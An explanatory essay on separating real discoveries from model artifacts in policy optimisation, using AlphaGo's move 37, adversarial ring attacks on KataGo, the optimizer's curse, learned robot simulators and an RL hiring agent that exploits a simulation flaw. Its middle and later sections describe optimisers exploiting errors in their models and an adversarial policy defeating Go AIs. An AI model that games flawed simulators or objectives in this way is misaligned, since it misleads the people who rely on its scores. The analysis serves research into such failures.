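# Telling real policy discoveries from model artifacts when an optimiser's plan surprises its designers

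## What a surprising policy lacks that AlphaGo's move 37 had

Policy optimisation uses a computer search to find the policy (such as a tax schedule, bus timetable or treatment rule) that scores best in a model of an economy, city or population. The search sometimes returns a policy that the model's builders didn't expect. The surprise may come from a fact about the world that people had overlooked, or from a mistake in the model. Either way, the analyst gets an unfamiliar policy with a high score. People who hope the surprise is a real discovery often cite AlphaGo's move 37, a surprising move in the board game Go that turned out to be good.

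### Move 37

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. Google DeepMind describes the program as a search guided by two neural networks, one that selects moves and one that predicts the winner. The networks learned first from expert human games and then by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which the program played against versions of itself and learned which actions earned the most reward.

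On the 37th move of the second game, AlphaGo put a black stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally against one of Lee's stones. Players call this a shoulder hit and normally make it closer to the edge. Google reported after the match that, based on its data, a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing the move. A viewer recalled in the online discussion *what was so great about move 37* that Michael Redmond, a top professional commentating live, put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it somewhere else, apparently thinking the move had been relayed incorrectly. Fan Hui, a professional who had lost to AlphaGo five months earlier, found the move odd and then beautiful. Lee took nearly 15 minutes to answer it.

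These reactions could not establish whether the move was good. AlphaGo went on to win the game, and the match by four games to one, which is better evidence. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, goes further and calls the move decisive, because a hundred or so moves later the stone stood where AlphaGo needed it. The move was sound and hard for a human to find, but analysis with later Go programs suggests that "decisive" is too strong. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) ran the game through KataGo, a strong open-source program, which would have made one other exchange first and then played the same move. David Wu, KataGo's main developer, added in *what was so great about move 37* that a recent KataGo network gives the move a probability of about 25% before any search. He also noted that the evaluation of the position hardly changes around that point, that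 Lee's reply was fine, and that both players had other options about as good.

Analysts can reach such a fine-grained verdict, separating the quality of one move from the result of the game, because anyone can set up the position again and play it out as often as they like. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* describes how KataGo's developers trained the program by self-play from positions in a famous old Go problem, without giving it the answer that humans believed correct, so that its solution would be independent of theirs.

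### Go programs also went wrong

Two games later, in game four, Lee played move 78 against AlphaGo, a wedge in the centre of the board. Google put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000, as it had for move 37. AlphaGo answered badly while estimating its own chance of winning at 70%. The rest of the game showed that this estimate was wrong. It had collapsed by move 87, and after a run of poor moves the program resigned. Programs of this kind save computation by dropping lines of play that look unpromising, and one commentator suspected that AlphaGo had dropped the line that mattered. An amateur later gave the same position to Leela Zero, another Go program, whose search had not included Lee's move after about five million simulated continuations. A second engine can therefore miss the same move as the first, and so fail to reveal an error that playing out the game would show.

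Researchers have since produced such errors on purpose. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learned only from its own side of each game, and could query KataGo's network to predict the replies. Training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The program won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and still won 72% when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move.

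The adversarial policy beats KataGo even though it plays Go so poorly that amateurs can beat it. It builds a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround it, and then encircles the surrounding ring. KataGo fails to rescue the ring, and its estimated chance of winning stays high many moves after the ring is beyond saving, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. Human experts can learn the trick and use it unaided. It also works on Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and several other programs.

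The adversary is to KataGo roughly what a policy optimiser is to its model. It searched for whatever scored best against one fixed target and found positions that the target misjudges, so its 97% win rate reflected KataGo's flaw and was very little evidence of skill at Go. Wang and colleagues could easily show this by testing the adversary against an amateur, who won.

Fixing the flaw has turned out to be much harder than finding it. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

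- KataGo's developers had added positions from the ring attack to its training, and the resulting networks stopped losing to the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues then trained that adversary a little further, with 8% of the computing power spent on the defence, and its win rate went from 0% back to 92%. Against a still later network, from May 2024, a new adversary won 56% of games even when KataGo searched 65,536 steps per move.
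- Nine alternating rounds of attack and defence produced a network that beat every earlier adversary. A freshly trained one beat it 81% of the time at a moderate search setting, for under 5% of the network's own training cost.
- A Go program with a different network design, a vision transformer, fell to ring attacks too.

They mainly suspect self-play, since a program that only plays copies of itself may never reach the positions it misjudges. In a 2026 interview with Lantz in *go lives*, the Go teacher Nate Morse described volunteers who still hunt for positions that KataGo misreads, so that the developers can train it on them.

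Another way to test whether a program has found something real is to see whether people can learn it. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried this with AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that taught itself chess from the rules alone. They looked for directions in the program's internal numerical representations that might correspond to chess concepts. They kept a concept only if another program could learn it from examples and it carried information absent from human games. They then gave four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, puzzles that illustrated these concepts, let them study AlphaZero's solutions, and tested them on new puzzles. All four improved, by 6, 16, 25 and 42 percentage points. The sample was very small, and Schut and colleagues call the human study preliminary. The study also depended on a program strong enough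 to grade the answers. Other researchers have extracted a teachable rule from a network trained to share a common fund, a task where answers could be checked only in trials with people.

### A surprise that anyone can check

Mathematics supplied an even cleaner case in July 2026. The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that take $n$ complex numbers to $n$ complex numbers by polynomial formulas. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how it stretches space near each point, and where the determinant is not zero the map is reversible nearby. The conjecture held that if the determinant is the same non-zero constant everywhere, the map as a whole has a polynomial inverse. On 20 July the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions, which the AI system Claude Fable had helped to find:

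$$F(x,y,z) = \big((1+xy)^3z + y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy),\;\; y + 3x(1+xy)^2z + 3xy^2(4+3xy),\;\; 2x - 3x^2y - x^3z\big)$$

The determinant is $-2$ everywhere, but the map has no inverse because it sends $(0,0,-\tfrac14)$, $(1,-\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}2)$ and $(-1,\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}2)$ all to $(-\tfrac14,0,0)$. A patient reader can check those three values by hand. Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, called this "an extremely quick verification" of an object that brute force was very unlikely to find. A generic map of this degree has only 360 free coefficients, 120 in each of its three polynomials, and 1,329 coefficients of the determinant would have to vanish. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the counterexample in a proof assistant in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated the day of the announcement.

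The explanation of the counterexample came later and is still incomplete. Tao rebuilt the map from the multiplication of simple polynomials, but at one step he reports a "miracle" for which he has no fully satisfactory geometric reason. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen explain which terms appear in the formula but leave the coefficients as an open problem. These gaps don't cast doubt on the result, because a counterexample can be checked completely without knowing why it works, whereas a surprising tax schedule has no such check.

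### Discoveries and artifacts

A *policy* is a rule for what to do in each situation, such as a government's tax schedule or AlphaGo's way of choosing a move from a position. A *simulator* is a model that analysts can run to predict what would happen if someone adopted a policy. An *optimiser* is a procedure, often reinforcement learning, that searches for the policy with the highest score in a model. The *objective* is the quantity the optimiser has to maximise, and it may leave out things people care about.

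A *discovery* is a surprising policy that works in the world, for a reason that holds in the world. An *artifact* is a surprising policy whose high score comes from an error or omission in the model, the data or the objective. If a city adopts an odd parking scheme and traffic falls because a large employer closed that year, the scheme is not a discovery, and the next city to copy it will not get the same result. A policy can also be part discovery and part artifact. A plan with a predicted gain of ten and an actual gain of three has a real benefit, but much of its score is error. Any search can be expected to overstate gains somewhat, which statisticians call the optimiser's curse.

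Artifacts come from three sources.

**The model gets causes wrong.** Strong pupils seek out private tutors, but a school simulator is built as if the tutoring caused their high marks, so the optimiser puts the whole budget into tutoring.

**The objective omits something.** An optimiser set to shorten the average wait at a clinic stops booking patients who need an interpreter, because their appointments run long.

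**Real people respond differently from simulated ones.** For example, a tax on sugary drinks that reduces purchases in the simulator leads shoppers in the actual town to drive across the county line to buy them.

Go is almost immune to the first two. AlphaGo's model of what a move does to the board was exact, because the rules fully determine it, and its objective was complete, because a player wants only to win. That objective explains some of its other strange moves. The program maximised its probability of winning and ignored the margin, so it would choose a 99% chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80% chance of winning by twenty, and commentators mistook the resulting slack moves for blunders. Those moves gave up nothing of value, but an optimiser with a public budget will just as readily sacrifice whatever its objective leaves out, at someone's expense.

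The Go programs failed because of the third source, their simulated opponents. AlphaGo had practised against versions of itself, and Lee played a move that this training had led it to almost entirely overlook. KataGo also failed against an opponent quite unlike the copies of itself it had trained against. If simulated opponents can mislead a program this badly in a game with fixed rules, simulated taxpayers and tenants deserve at least as much suspicion.

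### The checks that social policy lacks

A game of Go ends in an afternoon with a result both players accept, whereas the effects of a tax reform appear over years, mixed with those of recessions, elections and other events. People who agree on every figure may still disagree about whether the outcome was good, for example if inequality and growth both fell. Even a good outcome would not show that the surprising part of the reform caused it, just as AlphaGo's victory did not show that move 37 won the game. Judging the move's effect took replay, but nobody can return an economy to its state before the reform and try the other tax schedule. Governments can run trials, but these are slow and expensive, and they usually cover a small part of the population for a small part of the time that matters.

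Other models are easier to come by and offer a check, though Leela Zero's failure to find move 78 suggests that this check can be weak. Leela Zero learned in a similar way to AlphaGo, which also missed the move. Two economic models may likewise agree only because they share a dataset and the same textbook assumptions. When they disagree, there is no final score to show which is right. Expert opinion has the same problem. The commentators on move 37 were wrong at first but had a way to find out, whereas experts on housing or crime can dispute what causes what for decades.

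Policy has a difficulty that Go does not, because people change their behaviour when the rules change. Economists call this the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). Lucas began with the old observation that wages and prices rise faster in booms, and the inference, which he thought equally old, that permanent inflation would therefore produce a permanent boom. He considered this an obvious fallacy that had only recently become a cornerstone of the theory of economic policy. Hurtado, an economist at the Bank of Spain, explains that when a policymaker tries to exploit the trade-off seen in past data, people notice, expect higher inflation and adjust, so output gains less than the data suggested.

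Some invented numbers show how an optimiser would fall into this. Suppose unemployment is 5% whenever inflation matches what people expect, and drops by half a point for every point by which inflation exceeds expectations:

$$u = 5 - 0.5\,(\pi - \pi^e)$$

For decades people have expected 2% inflation, and actual inflation has varied between 0% and 4%. An analyst who fits a line to those decades gets $u = 6 - 0.5\pi$, with very little error. An optimiser set to minimise unemployment, with inflation capped at 10%, will choose 10%. This policy is surprising, and it scores very well because the line predicts 1% unemployment. Once people come to expect 10% inflation, unemployment returns to 5%, and the country has high inflation with no reduction in unemployment. The line was accurate while people expected 2% inflation, and it failed because the policy changed that expectation.

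Lucas concluded that policy analysis needs models whose parameters describe things a policy does not change, such as people's tastes, the available technology and resource limits. That advice reshaped macroeconomics, but it is hard to follow. Uneasy Money's *All New Classical Models Are Subject to the Lucas Critique* (2015) argues that the models economists built to avoid the problem also suffer from it. Behaviour also does not always shift as the critique predicts. One test on British data found that the demand for money stayed much the same when the process governing its supply changed. An analyst therefore has to find out in each case whether behaviour will change under a new policy, and often the only way to do so is to adopt the policy.

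Even with behaviour held fixed, past data may not identify the right model. In the tutoring example, suppose that hours of tutoring $X$ and exam marks $Y$, each rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.5. One analyst writes $Y = 0.5X + e$, where $e$ is random noise with variance 0.75, and takes it to mean that tutoring raises marks. Another writes $X = 0.5Y + e'$, where $e'$ is noise with the same variance, and takes it to mean that strong pupils get tutors. Both equations generate exactly the same distribution of hours and marks, so a million more school records of the same kind would not help decide between them. Yet an extra unit of tutoring raises marks by half a unit in the first model and has no effect in the second, so an optimiser will spend everything on tutors if it runs on the first and nothing if it runs on the second.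 A school district could find out which model is right by assigning tutoring by lottery, but no one can assign a national tax code that way.

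## Why a search over many policies picks out the model's errors

A search can overstate its gains even when its model is unbiased. Suppose an analyst scores ten bus timetables, and each score equals the timetable's true value plus a random error that averages zero. If she picked a timetable before seeing the scores, its score would be right on average. But if she picks the timetable with the highest score, that score will be too high on average, because a timetable is more likely to rank first when its error is positive. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006).

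### How large the overestimate is

Let $\mu_i$ be the true value of policy $i$ and $V_i$ its score, with an error $V_i - \mu_i$ that averages zero. Call the policy with the highest score $w$, for winner, and the policy with the highest true value $b$, for best. Then

$$V_w - \mu_w \;\ge\; V_w - \mu_b \;\ge\; V_b - \mu_b$$

The left-hand inequality holds because no policy is worth more than $b$, and the right-hand one because no policy scores higher than $w$. The last term is the error of a fixed policy, so it averages zero. The winner's overestimate therefore averages at least zero, and more than zero if errors ever change which policy wins. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives this proof, which holds for any error distribution with mean zero.

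The size of the overestimate does depend on the shape. Suppose that all the policies are equally good and that their errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1. The chance that all $n$ errors fall below some value $v$ is $F(v)^n$, where $F$ is the normal distribution function, and the average of the largest error follows from that:

| Number of policies searched | 3 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
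|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average overestimate of the winner | 0.85 | 1.54 | 2.51 | 3.24 | 4.86 |

If a model predicts the average commute with an error of 2 minutes, the best of 1,000 timetables will appear to save about six and a half minutes even if none is better than today's. The overestimate grows slowly with the number of policies, and going from 1,000 to a million adds only about 1.6 standard deviations.

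The overestimate is largest when the policies are equally good. Smith and Winkler also considered three policies whose true values are evenly spaced. When the gap between neighbours equals one standard deviation of the error, the search picks the best policy 73% of the time and overestimates the winner by 0.54. At a gap of three standard deviations, it picks the best policy 98% of the time and the overestimate drops to 0.07. The 2006 paper gave the overestimate at the smaller gap as 0.22, a mistake that Smith and Winkler's *Correction* (2007) traced to their simulation.

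Errors that all the policies share do less harm than errors that differ between policies, because they have less effect on which policy is chosen. If a model is too optimistic about next year's growth, for example, every tax schedule looks better by a similar amount and the ranking barely changes. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good options. The analyst is equally likely to overrate or underrate each one by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that the analyst overrates at least one option and so chooses an overrated one. If the errors are always the same, that chance is 50%, and the chosen option's score is right on average.

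### A correction that can reverse the ranking

Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, finds fault with the estimate of the winning policy's value but not with the decision to pick it. Whether that decision should also change depends on how reliable the different scores are.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each score as a noisy measurement and combine it with what the analyst believed beforehand. If true values have a prior mean $m$ and standard deviation $\tau$, and a score $V$ has an error with standard deviation $\sigma$, both normally distributed, the corrected estimate is

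$$\hat\mu = m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}\,(V - m)$$

The fraction lies between 0 and 1, so the formula moves every score towards the prior mean, and it moves noisier scores a larger share of the way. If the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, a policy A that scores 5 with a standard error of 1 keeps 4/5 of its score, or 4.0. A policy B that scores 8 with a standard error of 4 keeps 4/20, or 1.6. B scored well above A in the search, but A is the better choice, and B would have needed a score above 20 to overtake it.

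If B's error had also been 1, its corrected score would have been 6.4 and it would still have won. When every policy has the same prior and the same size of error, the correction applies the same formula to all of them, so their order can't change. The optimiser's curse is therefore a reason to expect a smaller gain from a surprising winner. To argue that a different policy is better, an analyst also needs a reason to think that the winner's score is less reliable than the others, or that policies of its kind are less likely to work. She often has one, because a policy that nobody expected tends to be unlike anything in the data, which makes the model's predictions about it rough.

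Even after the correction, B has about a one in nine chance of being the better policy, because A's true value still has a standard deviation of about 0.9 and B's about 1.8. An analyst who always follows the corrected ranking will do well on average but will miss the cases where the lower-ranked policy is better.

The weak point is the prior. Ben-Haim asks where the analyst should get these probability distributions, which is hard to answer for policies found by an optimiser, since few of them have a track record. Raising the prior standard deviation from 2 to 5 puts B back ahead, by 4.9 to 4.8. Two economists could therefore agree on both scores and both error sizes and still disagree about which policy to adopt, because one thinks large improvements on current policy are rare and the other thinks they are fairly common.

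### A job-training programme that won and then failed

Econometricians have developed corrections for the curse that need no prior, and one of their test cases looks like a clear example of it. Between 1985 and 1988 the JOBSTART trial offered training and help finding work to randomly chosen high-school dropouts at 13 sites in the United States. At 12 sites the effect on earnings was small and statistically insignificant. At the other, the Center for Employment Training in San Jose, participants earned over $6,500 more than the control group across the third and fourth years. The US Department of Labor then tried to reproduce the San Jose programme at 12 new sites. The estimated effect there was a loss of $1,135, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

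Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023), in *Inference on Winners*, asked whether luck could explain the disappointment. Their simulations, calibrated to the JOBSTART results, showed that this was plausible. The usual method overestimated the effect at the winning site about 85% of the time, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect only about 80% of the time.

Their correction uses the gap between the winner and the runner-up. A site wins only if its score beats the runner-up's, so a winning score follows a normal distribution with everything below the runner-up's score cut off. The corrected estimate is the true effect that would make the observed score the median of that truncated distribution. If the standard error is 1 and the runner-up scored 2, a winning score of 2.5 is corrected to about 1.4, because luck could easily explain such a small lead. A winning score of 5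 stays at 5.0, because a site with a true effect that large would almost always beat the runner-up's score.

San Jose was a clear winner. The correction changed its estimate by at most $3, and the corrected forecast for the new sites, assuming the programme worked equally well there, contained only gains. The original evaluators had not published standard errors, so Andrews and colleagues had to reconstruct them, but the errors would have to be at least 1.72 times larger to change the conclusion, which would contradict the significance levels the evaluators did publish. The programme seems to have worked in San Jose and then failed elsewhere for other reasons. The evaluators of the replication pointed to the San Jose centre's close ties with local employers and its training for jobs in demand locally. A correction for selection can establish that a gain was real where it was measured, but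 whether the gain will appear in the next city depends on what produced it.

Selection mattered more in their other application, on where families with housing vouchers might move. Andrews and colleagues picked the neighbourhoods with the best estimated prospects for poor children in each of the 50 largest US commuting zones. The uncorrected estimates implied that children there would end up 12.25 percentile points higher in the income distribution than children in the neighbourhoods where voucher families typically lived. Their preferred correction lowered this to 10.27 and made the confidence intervals about three times as wide. Luck had therefore inflated the estimates for the chosen neighbourhoods, but moving there still looked well worthwhile.

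Simpler fixes have drawbacks. An analyst can choose the winner with half the data and evaluate it with the other half, which removes the winner's curse entirely. But choices based on half the data are worse, and in the JOBSTART simulations the site chosen this way had a true effect 26% smaller on average. Analysts also commonly estimate the prior from the data, assuming it is normal. In simulations based on the neighbourhood data, intervals built this way contained the true value as little as 1% of the time in some commuting zones and over 80% of the time in others, and they tended to do worst where the normal assumption fitted worst.

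### Model exploitation

All these corrections deal with sampling error, which shrinks as a trial recruits more people. A mistake in a simulator's equations stays the same size however often the analyst runs the simulator, and standard errors don't measure it. The simulator also tends to make similar errors for similar policies, so an optimiser that improves its policy in small steps can climb towards an error as steadily as towards a real gain. This drift towards situations in which the simulator is wrong in the optimiser's favour is called *model exploitation*. The slow growth in the table above applies only to independent random errors, so it gives no reason to expect slow growth here.

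The optimiser that chose 10% inflation in the earlier example exploited its model in this way, because the fitted line held for past inflation rates but failed at that one. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) point out in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* that a model can be 99% accurate on average and still fail at a single step that an optimiser learns to visit repeatedly. KataGo's adversary exploited roughly this kind of failure in positions with ring-shaped groups, and a program that hired workers in a simulated labour market exploited one caused by a mistake in the simulation's code.

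*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) measured the effect on ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. The robot's developers had published a learned simulator, a neural network that takes the robot's latest movements and joint commands and predicts its next movements. They had also published a recording of 200 seconds of simulated trotting on flat ground. Singh rebuilt the simulator from that recording, used reinforcement learning to train walking policies inside it, and ran them in a separate physics model. The developers' own walking policy fell in only 1 of 80 episodes there, which suggests that the physics model was a fair test.

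Policies trained in three of the rebuilt simulators fell in all 80 episodes in the physics model, although at most 0.2% of their episodes in the learned simulators had ended in a fall. Their simulated scores ranged from 3.79 to 5.13. A policy trained in the developers' original simulator fell in just 10% of episodes in the physics model, but its simulated score was 2.07. The only one of the four policies that could walk therefore had the lowest simulated score.

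The robot never falls in the recording, so the simulators had no examples of falls to learn from. When Singh gave them the true lead-up to real falls, they predicted at most 12% of the falls. Reinforcement learning then found ways of moving that would topple a real robot but incurred no penalty in the simulator. A simulated economy fitted to thirty years without a bank run could similarly fail to predict that a policy would cause one.

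Singh's evidence is limited to one robot with one gait, and the robot's falls were simulated by the physics model rather than observed in reality. Still, the comparison is unusually direct because the same policies ran in both places.

### Distance from the data as a warning sign

The failed policies' simulated states and commands also lay 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the training data than those of the developers' policy, compared with 1.9 times for the policy trained in the original simulator. An analyst can compute a distance like this before trying a policy in the real world, for example by checking whether a proposed tax schedule combines rates that no country in the dataset has combined.

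When a policy is far from the data, the simulator's prediction is a guess, though it may be correct. Move 37 was also far from the human games that AlphaGo first learned from. AlphaGo could explore such moves safely because the rules of Go are as exact in unfamiliar positions as in familiar ones. A fitted model of an economy isn't guaranteed to stay accurate for unfamiliar policies. An analyst can therefore use distance to identify which policies need evidence from outside the model, but not to separate discoveries from artifacts, because both tend to be far from the data.

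A simulator can predict recorded data accurately and still produce policies that fail. Singh fine-tuned 18 copies of the original simulator on data from the physics model, and all 18 predicted the robot's motion better than the original did, both one step and eight steps ahead. Yet 13 of them produced policies that failed to walk. A more useful check was to run the developers' policy, already known to walk, in each simulator and see whether it still walked. This check ranked the simulators well, with a rank correlation of about 0.8, although Singh cautions that the correlation may only reflect how far each copy had moved from the original. An economist can run a similar check by simulating the current tax code and comparing the result with actual revenue. A simulator that fails this test is unfit for a search, but one that passes could still be badly wrong about a tax schedule very different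 from the current one.

### What the remedies cost

The most common remedy is pessimism. The analyst subtracts a penalty from the score of any policy that strays from the data, so that the optimiser maximises

$$V - \lambda u$$

where $u$ measures the model's uncertainty and $\lambda$ sets how cautious to be. If $u$ is the size of the error, policies A and B from the earlier example tie at 4 when $\lambda$ is 1, and any heavier penalty favours A. This guards against the artifacts, but it rejects B in the one case in nine where B is really better, and nobody finds out. A penalty for departing from human games would have counted against move 37 as well.

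If the penalty is too heavy, the optimiser may stop doing anything useful. Singh trained two policies in a rebuilt simulator with an uncertainty penalty, and one stood still while the other fell in every episode. In a simulator trained on 6 million steps of physics data, the policy learned to end each episode after a single step, because the penalty outweighed any reward for walking. Singh attributes part of this to design mistakes in training that simulator. Even without such mistakes, a heavy enough penalty will make a tax optimiser return the current tax code.

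Pessimism also requires a measure of uncertainty, which researchers usually get from an *ensemble*, a set of models trained for the same job. Where the models disagree, the analyst trusts them less. The developers' robot simulator has five predictors, and their disagreement was a good guide to which errors were larger, with a rank correlation of 0.90 a hundred steps ahead. But it greatly understated the size of the errors. Only 4.6% of outcomes fell within one standard deviation of the prediction, compared with the roughly 68% expected from an accurate measure. The understatement grew with the length of the forecast, from a factor of 6.6 at one step to 31 at a hundred, so no single value of $\lambda$ could correct for it.

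One reason is that the five predictors shared 89% of their parameters. Five models that Singh trained independently were about twice as well calibrated, though still far too confident. Even separately trained models can make the same mistake, as Leela Zero and AlphaGo did in overlooking Lee Sedol's move 78. Models built on rival causal theories, like those in the long dispute over Forrester's model of a city, are less likely to share an error. But if a policy works through a mechanism that only one of five models includes, the other four won't predict its benefit, and an analyst who requires the models to agree will reject a real discovery.

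Dann and colleagues take another approach, which is to train the simulator against the policies that would exploit it. They want the simulator $\widehat M$ that solves

$$\min_{\widehat M}\,\max_{\pi}\,\big|V_\pi(M) - V_\pi(\widehat M)\big|$$

Here $M$ is the real world and $V_\pi$ is the value of policy $\pi$, so the simulator has to be accurate about whichever policy's value it currently estimates least accurately. In practice, the method runs in rounds. A second network, the critic, learns to distinguish real outcomes from simulated ones. A policy then receives reward for reaching situations where the critic detects large errors. The researchers collect real data in those situations and retrain the simulator on it.

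On five standard control problems, this cut prediction errors by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20 in the regions where the dynamics are most delicate. On one of them, a pendulum, the average error rose because the simulator became more accurate in difficult situations but lost some accuracy in ordinary ones. Dann and colleagues then trained new policies for four tasks entirely inside the finished simulators, and all four policies came close to the best achievable performance in the real environment. Policies trained in conventionally built simulators failed on three of the four tasks, although both methods used the same million steps of real experience.

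This approach doesn't reject unfamiliar policies, so it should miss fewer discoveries than a penalty does. But it requires experiments, and each round collects data under the policies that the simulator gets most wrong. In these studies the "real environment" was a physics engine, where a million steps are easy to run and a crash hurts nobody. A government using the method on taxes would have to impose on actual taxpayers the schedules whose effects its economists understand least, then wait a year or more for each round of results.

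## A hiring strategy that came from a mistake in the simulation

Model exploitation is easiest to diagnose when the correct solution is already known. In *From Individual Learning to Market Equilibrium*, Zhang and Chen (2025) trained a reinforcement learning agent to act as a firm hiring workers in a standard economic model whose solution economists can calculate. The agent learned to advertise very few jobs, which was more profitable than the calculated strategy.

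### The model and the surprise

In the model's labour market, firms and unemployed workers take time to find each other. Each quarter, a firm chooses how many vacancies to post, and 1.44% of existing jobs end. *Market tightness*, written $\theta$, is the number of vacancies per unemployed worker. In a tight market, vacancies take longer to fill, and workers can bargain for higher wages because they could easily find another job.

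With the workforce scaled to 1 and parameter values based mostly on Japanese data, a firm's quarterly profit and the wage it pays are

$$\text{profit} = l^{2/3} - w\,l - c\,v, \qquad w = 0.5\,l^{-1/3} + 0.4\,b + 0.6\,c\,\theta$$

Here $l$ is the number of workers employed, $v$ the number of vacancies, $c = 0.268$ the cost of posting a vacancy, and $b$ the unemployment benefit. The exponent 2/3 means each extra worker adds less output than the one before.

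The theory assumes a large number of firms, each too small to affect $\theta$. Each firm posts vacancies until one more would cost as much as it brings in. This gives a single equilibrium, with tightness of 0.78, a wage of 0.83 and unemployment of 3.3%. Profit is about 0.168 per quarter, which is output of 0.978 minus 0.803 in wages and 0.007 in vacancy costs.

When Zhang and Chen trained their agent on the same equations, its reward levelled off, which normally means that training has succeeded. But tightness had settled near 0.1, a level at which unemployment at least doubles. If the benefit stays at its equilibrium level, the equations imply that the wage is below 0.75 and profit is about 0.27, roughly 60% more than in theory. If the benefit falls along with wages, profit is nearer 0.3.

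### Tracing the extra profit

To find out where the money came from, Zhang and Chen differentiated the agent's long-run profit with respect to the number of vacancies. At the agent's best choice, the effects of one more vacancy must cancel out:

$$(f' - w - w'l)\,\frac{\partial l}{\partial v} \;-\; c \;-\; l\,\frac{\partial w}{\partial \theta}\,\frac{\partial \theta}{\partial v} \;=\; 0$$

The first term is the gain from the extra workers, where $f'$ is the output added by one more worker and $w'$ is the effect of a larger workforce on the wage. The second is the cost of posting the vacancy. The third is a pay rise for everyone the firm already employs, because an extra vacancy tightens the market, which raises wages. In the theory the third term is zero, since no firm is big enough to change $\theta$.

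In the simulation, the wage formula gives $\partial w/\partial\theta = 0.6c$, and with unemployment held fixed, $\partial\theta/\partial v = 1/u$, where $u$ is the unemployment rate. At the theoretical equilibrium the third term is therefore $0.6c \times l/u$, nearly 18 times the cost of posting the vacancy. The agent avoids this cost by posting fewer vacancies and accepting a smaller workforce at a lower wage.

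The term is there because the simulation computes tightness by dividing the agent's own vacancies by the number of unemployed, which makes one firm the entire market. Chen (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Search-Matching Model of Labor Market Fluctuations*, a companion paper on nearly the same model, states that the economy contains only one firm. Economists often let one representative firm stand for many. This is harmless in a derivation because they solve the firm's problem with $\theta$ held fixed and only afterwards require $\theta$ to equal $v/u$. The simulation applied both steps at once, which gave the firm control over the tightness it was supposed to take as given.

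Both the equation and the simulation show that the extra profit came from hiring less. Zhang and Chen's introduction describes the agent as over-hiring to push wages down, so an analyst who had only that explanation could have had the strategy backwards. Hiring more does lower the wage in this model, through the $w'l$ term, but firms in the theoretical equilibrium already take that into account.

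### A second error, which is less certain

Suppose the firm can't affect tightness, so the third term disappears. In the long run hires must replace departures, so each vacancy posted every quarter supports $q/\lambda$ workers, where $q$ is the chance of filling a vacancy and $\lambda = 0.0144$ is the share of jobs that end. The condition becomes

$$f' - w - w'l = \frac{\lambda c}{q}, \qquad\text{whereas the theory has}\qquad f' - w - w'l = \frac{(r+\lambda)\,c}{q}$$

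with an interest rate of $r = 0.01$ per quarter. The theory's cost is larger by a factor of

$$1 + \frac{r}{\lambda} = 1 + \frac{0.01}{0.0144} \approx 1.69$$

Zhang and Chen conclude that the agent ignores the interest a firm could have earned on the money it spends on hiring. The average job lasts $1/\lambda$, or about 69 quarters, so the forgone interest adds up to 69% of the cost. To correct this, they charge the agent $1.69c$ per vacancy.

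Chen's companion paper gives a reason to doubt this. It derives the theory's $r + \lambda$ from a firm that pays the plain cost $c$ and discounts future profits by $1/(1+r)$. The agent's discount factor of 0.99 almost exactly equals $1/(1+r)$, so a well-trained agent should already allow for the interest. The smaller figure comes from comparing long-run profits, which ignores the delay between paying for a vacancy and earning anything from the new worker.

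The dispute matters little for the main result, because neither outcome comes close to explaining a fall in equilibrium tightness to 0.1. If Zhang and Chen are right, the understated cost would raise tightness from 0.78 to only about 0.81. If they are wrong, their remedy would lower it to about 0.74.

### The correction

To stop the agent from controlling the market, Zhang and Chen fixed tightness at a guessed value and trained the agent to do as well as it could at that value. They then worked out what tightness would be if every firm behaved like the agent, used the result as the next guess, and repeated this until the value settled. This is a form of *mean-field* learning, in which one agent responds to the average behaviour of a large population. They also ran *ablations*, versions with only one of the two corrections.

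| Version | Market tightness |
|---|---|
| Theoretical equilibrium | 0.78 |
| Original agent | about 0.1 |
| Higher vacancy cost only | far below equilibrium |
| Fixed tightness only | above equilibrium |
| Both corrections | fluctuates around 0.78 |

With both corrections, unemployment and vacancies also came close to their theoretical values. The agent learned to post fewer vacancies per unemployed worker as unemployment rises, and this rule passes close to the theoretical equilibrium. Zhang and Chen prove that the procedure converges if the agent's policy and the market's response both change gradually enough, though they can't verify this condition for a neural network.

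The result with fixed tightness alone supports their view of the second error, since tightness came out too high, but imperfect training might also produce a gap of that size. The first correction clearly accounts for most of the effect, and it is also the one with a sound derivation.

### Whether the strategy is an artifact everywhere

Zhang and Chen wanted to simulate a competitive market, so the strategy was an error for their purpose. In a remote town where a mine posts nearly all the vacancies, the original simulation would be the more realistic of the two. The agent had rediscovered a well-known idea. Economists call an employer's power over wages *monopsony*, a term that dates from Joan Robinson's work in 1933.

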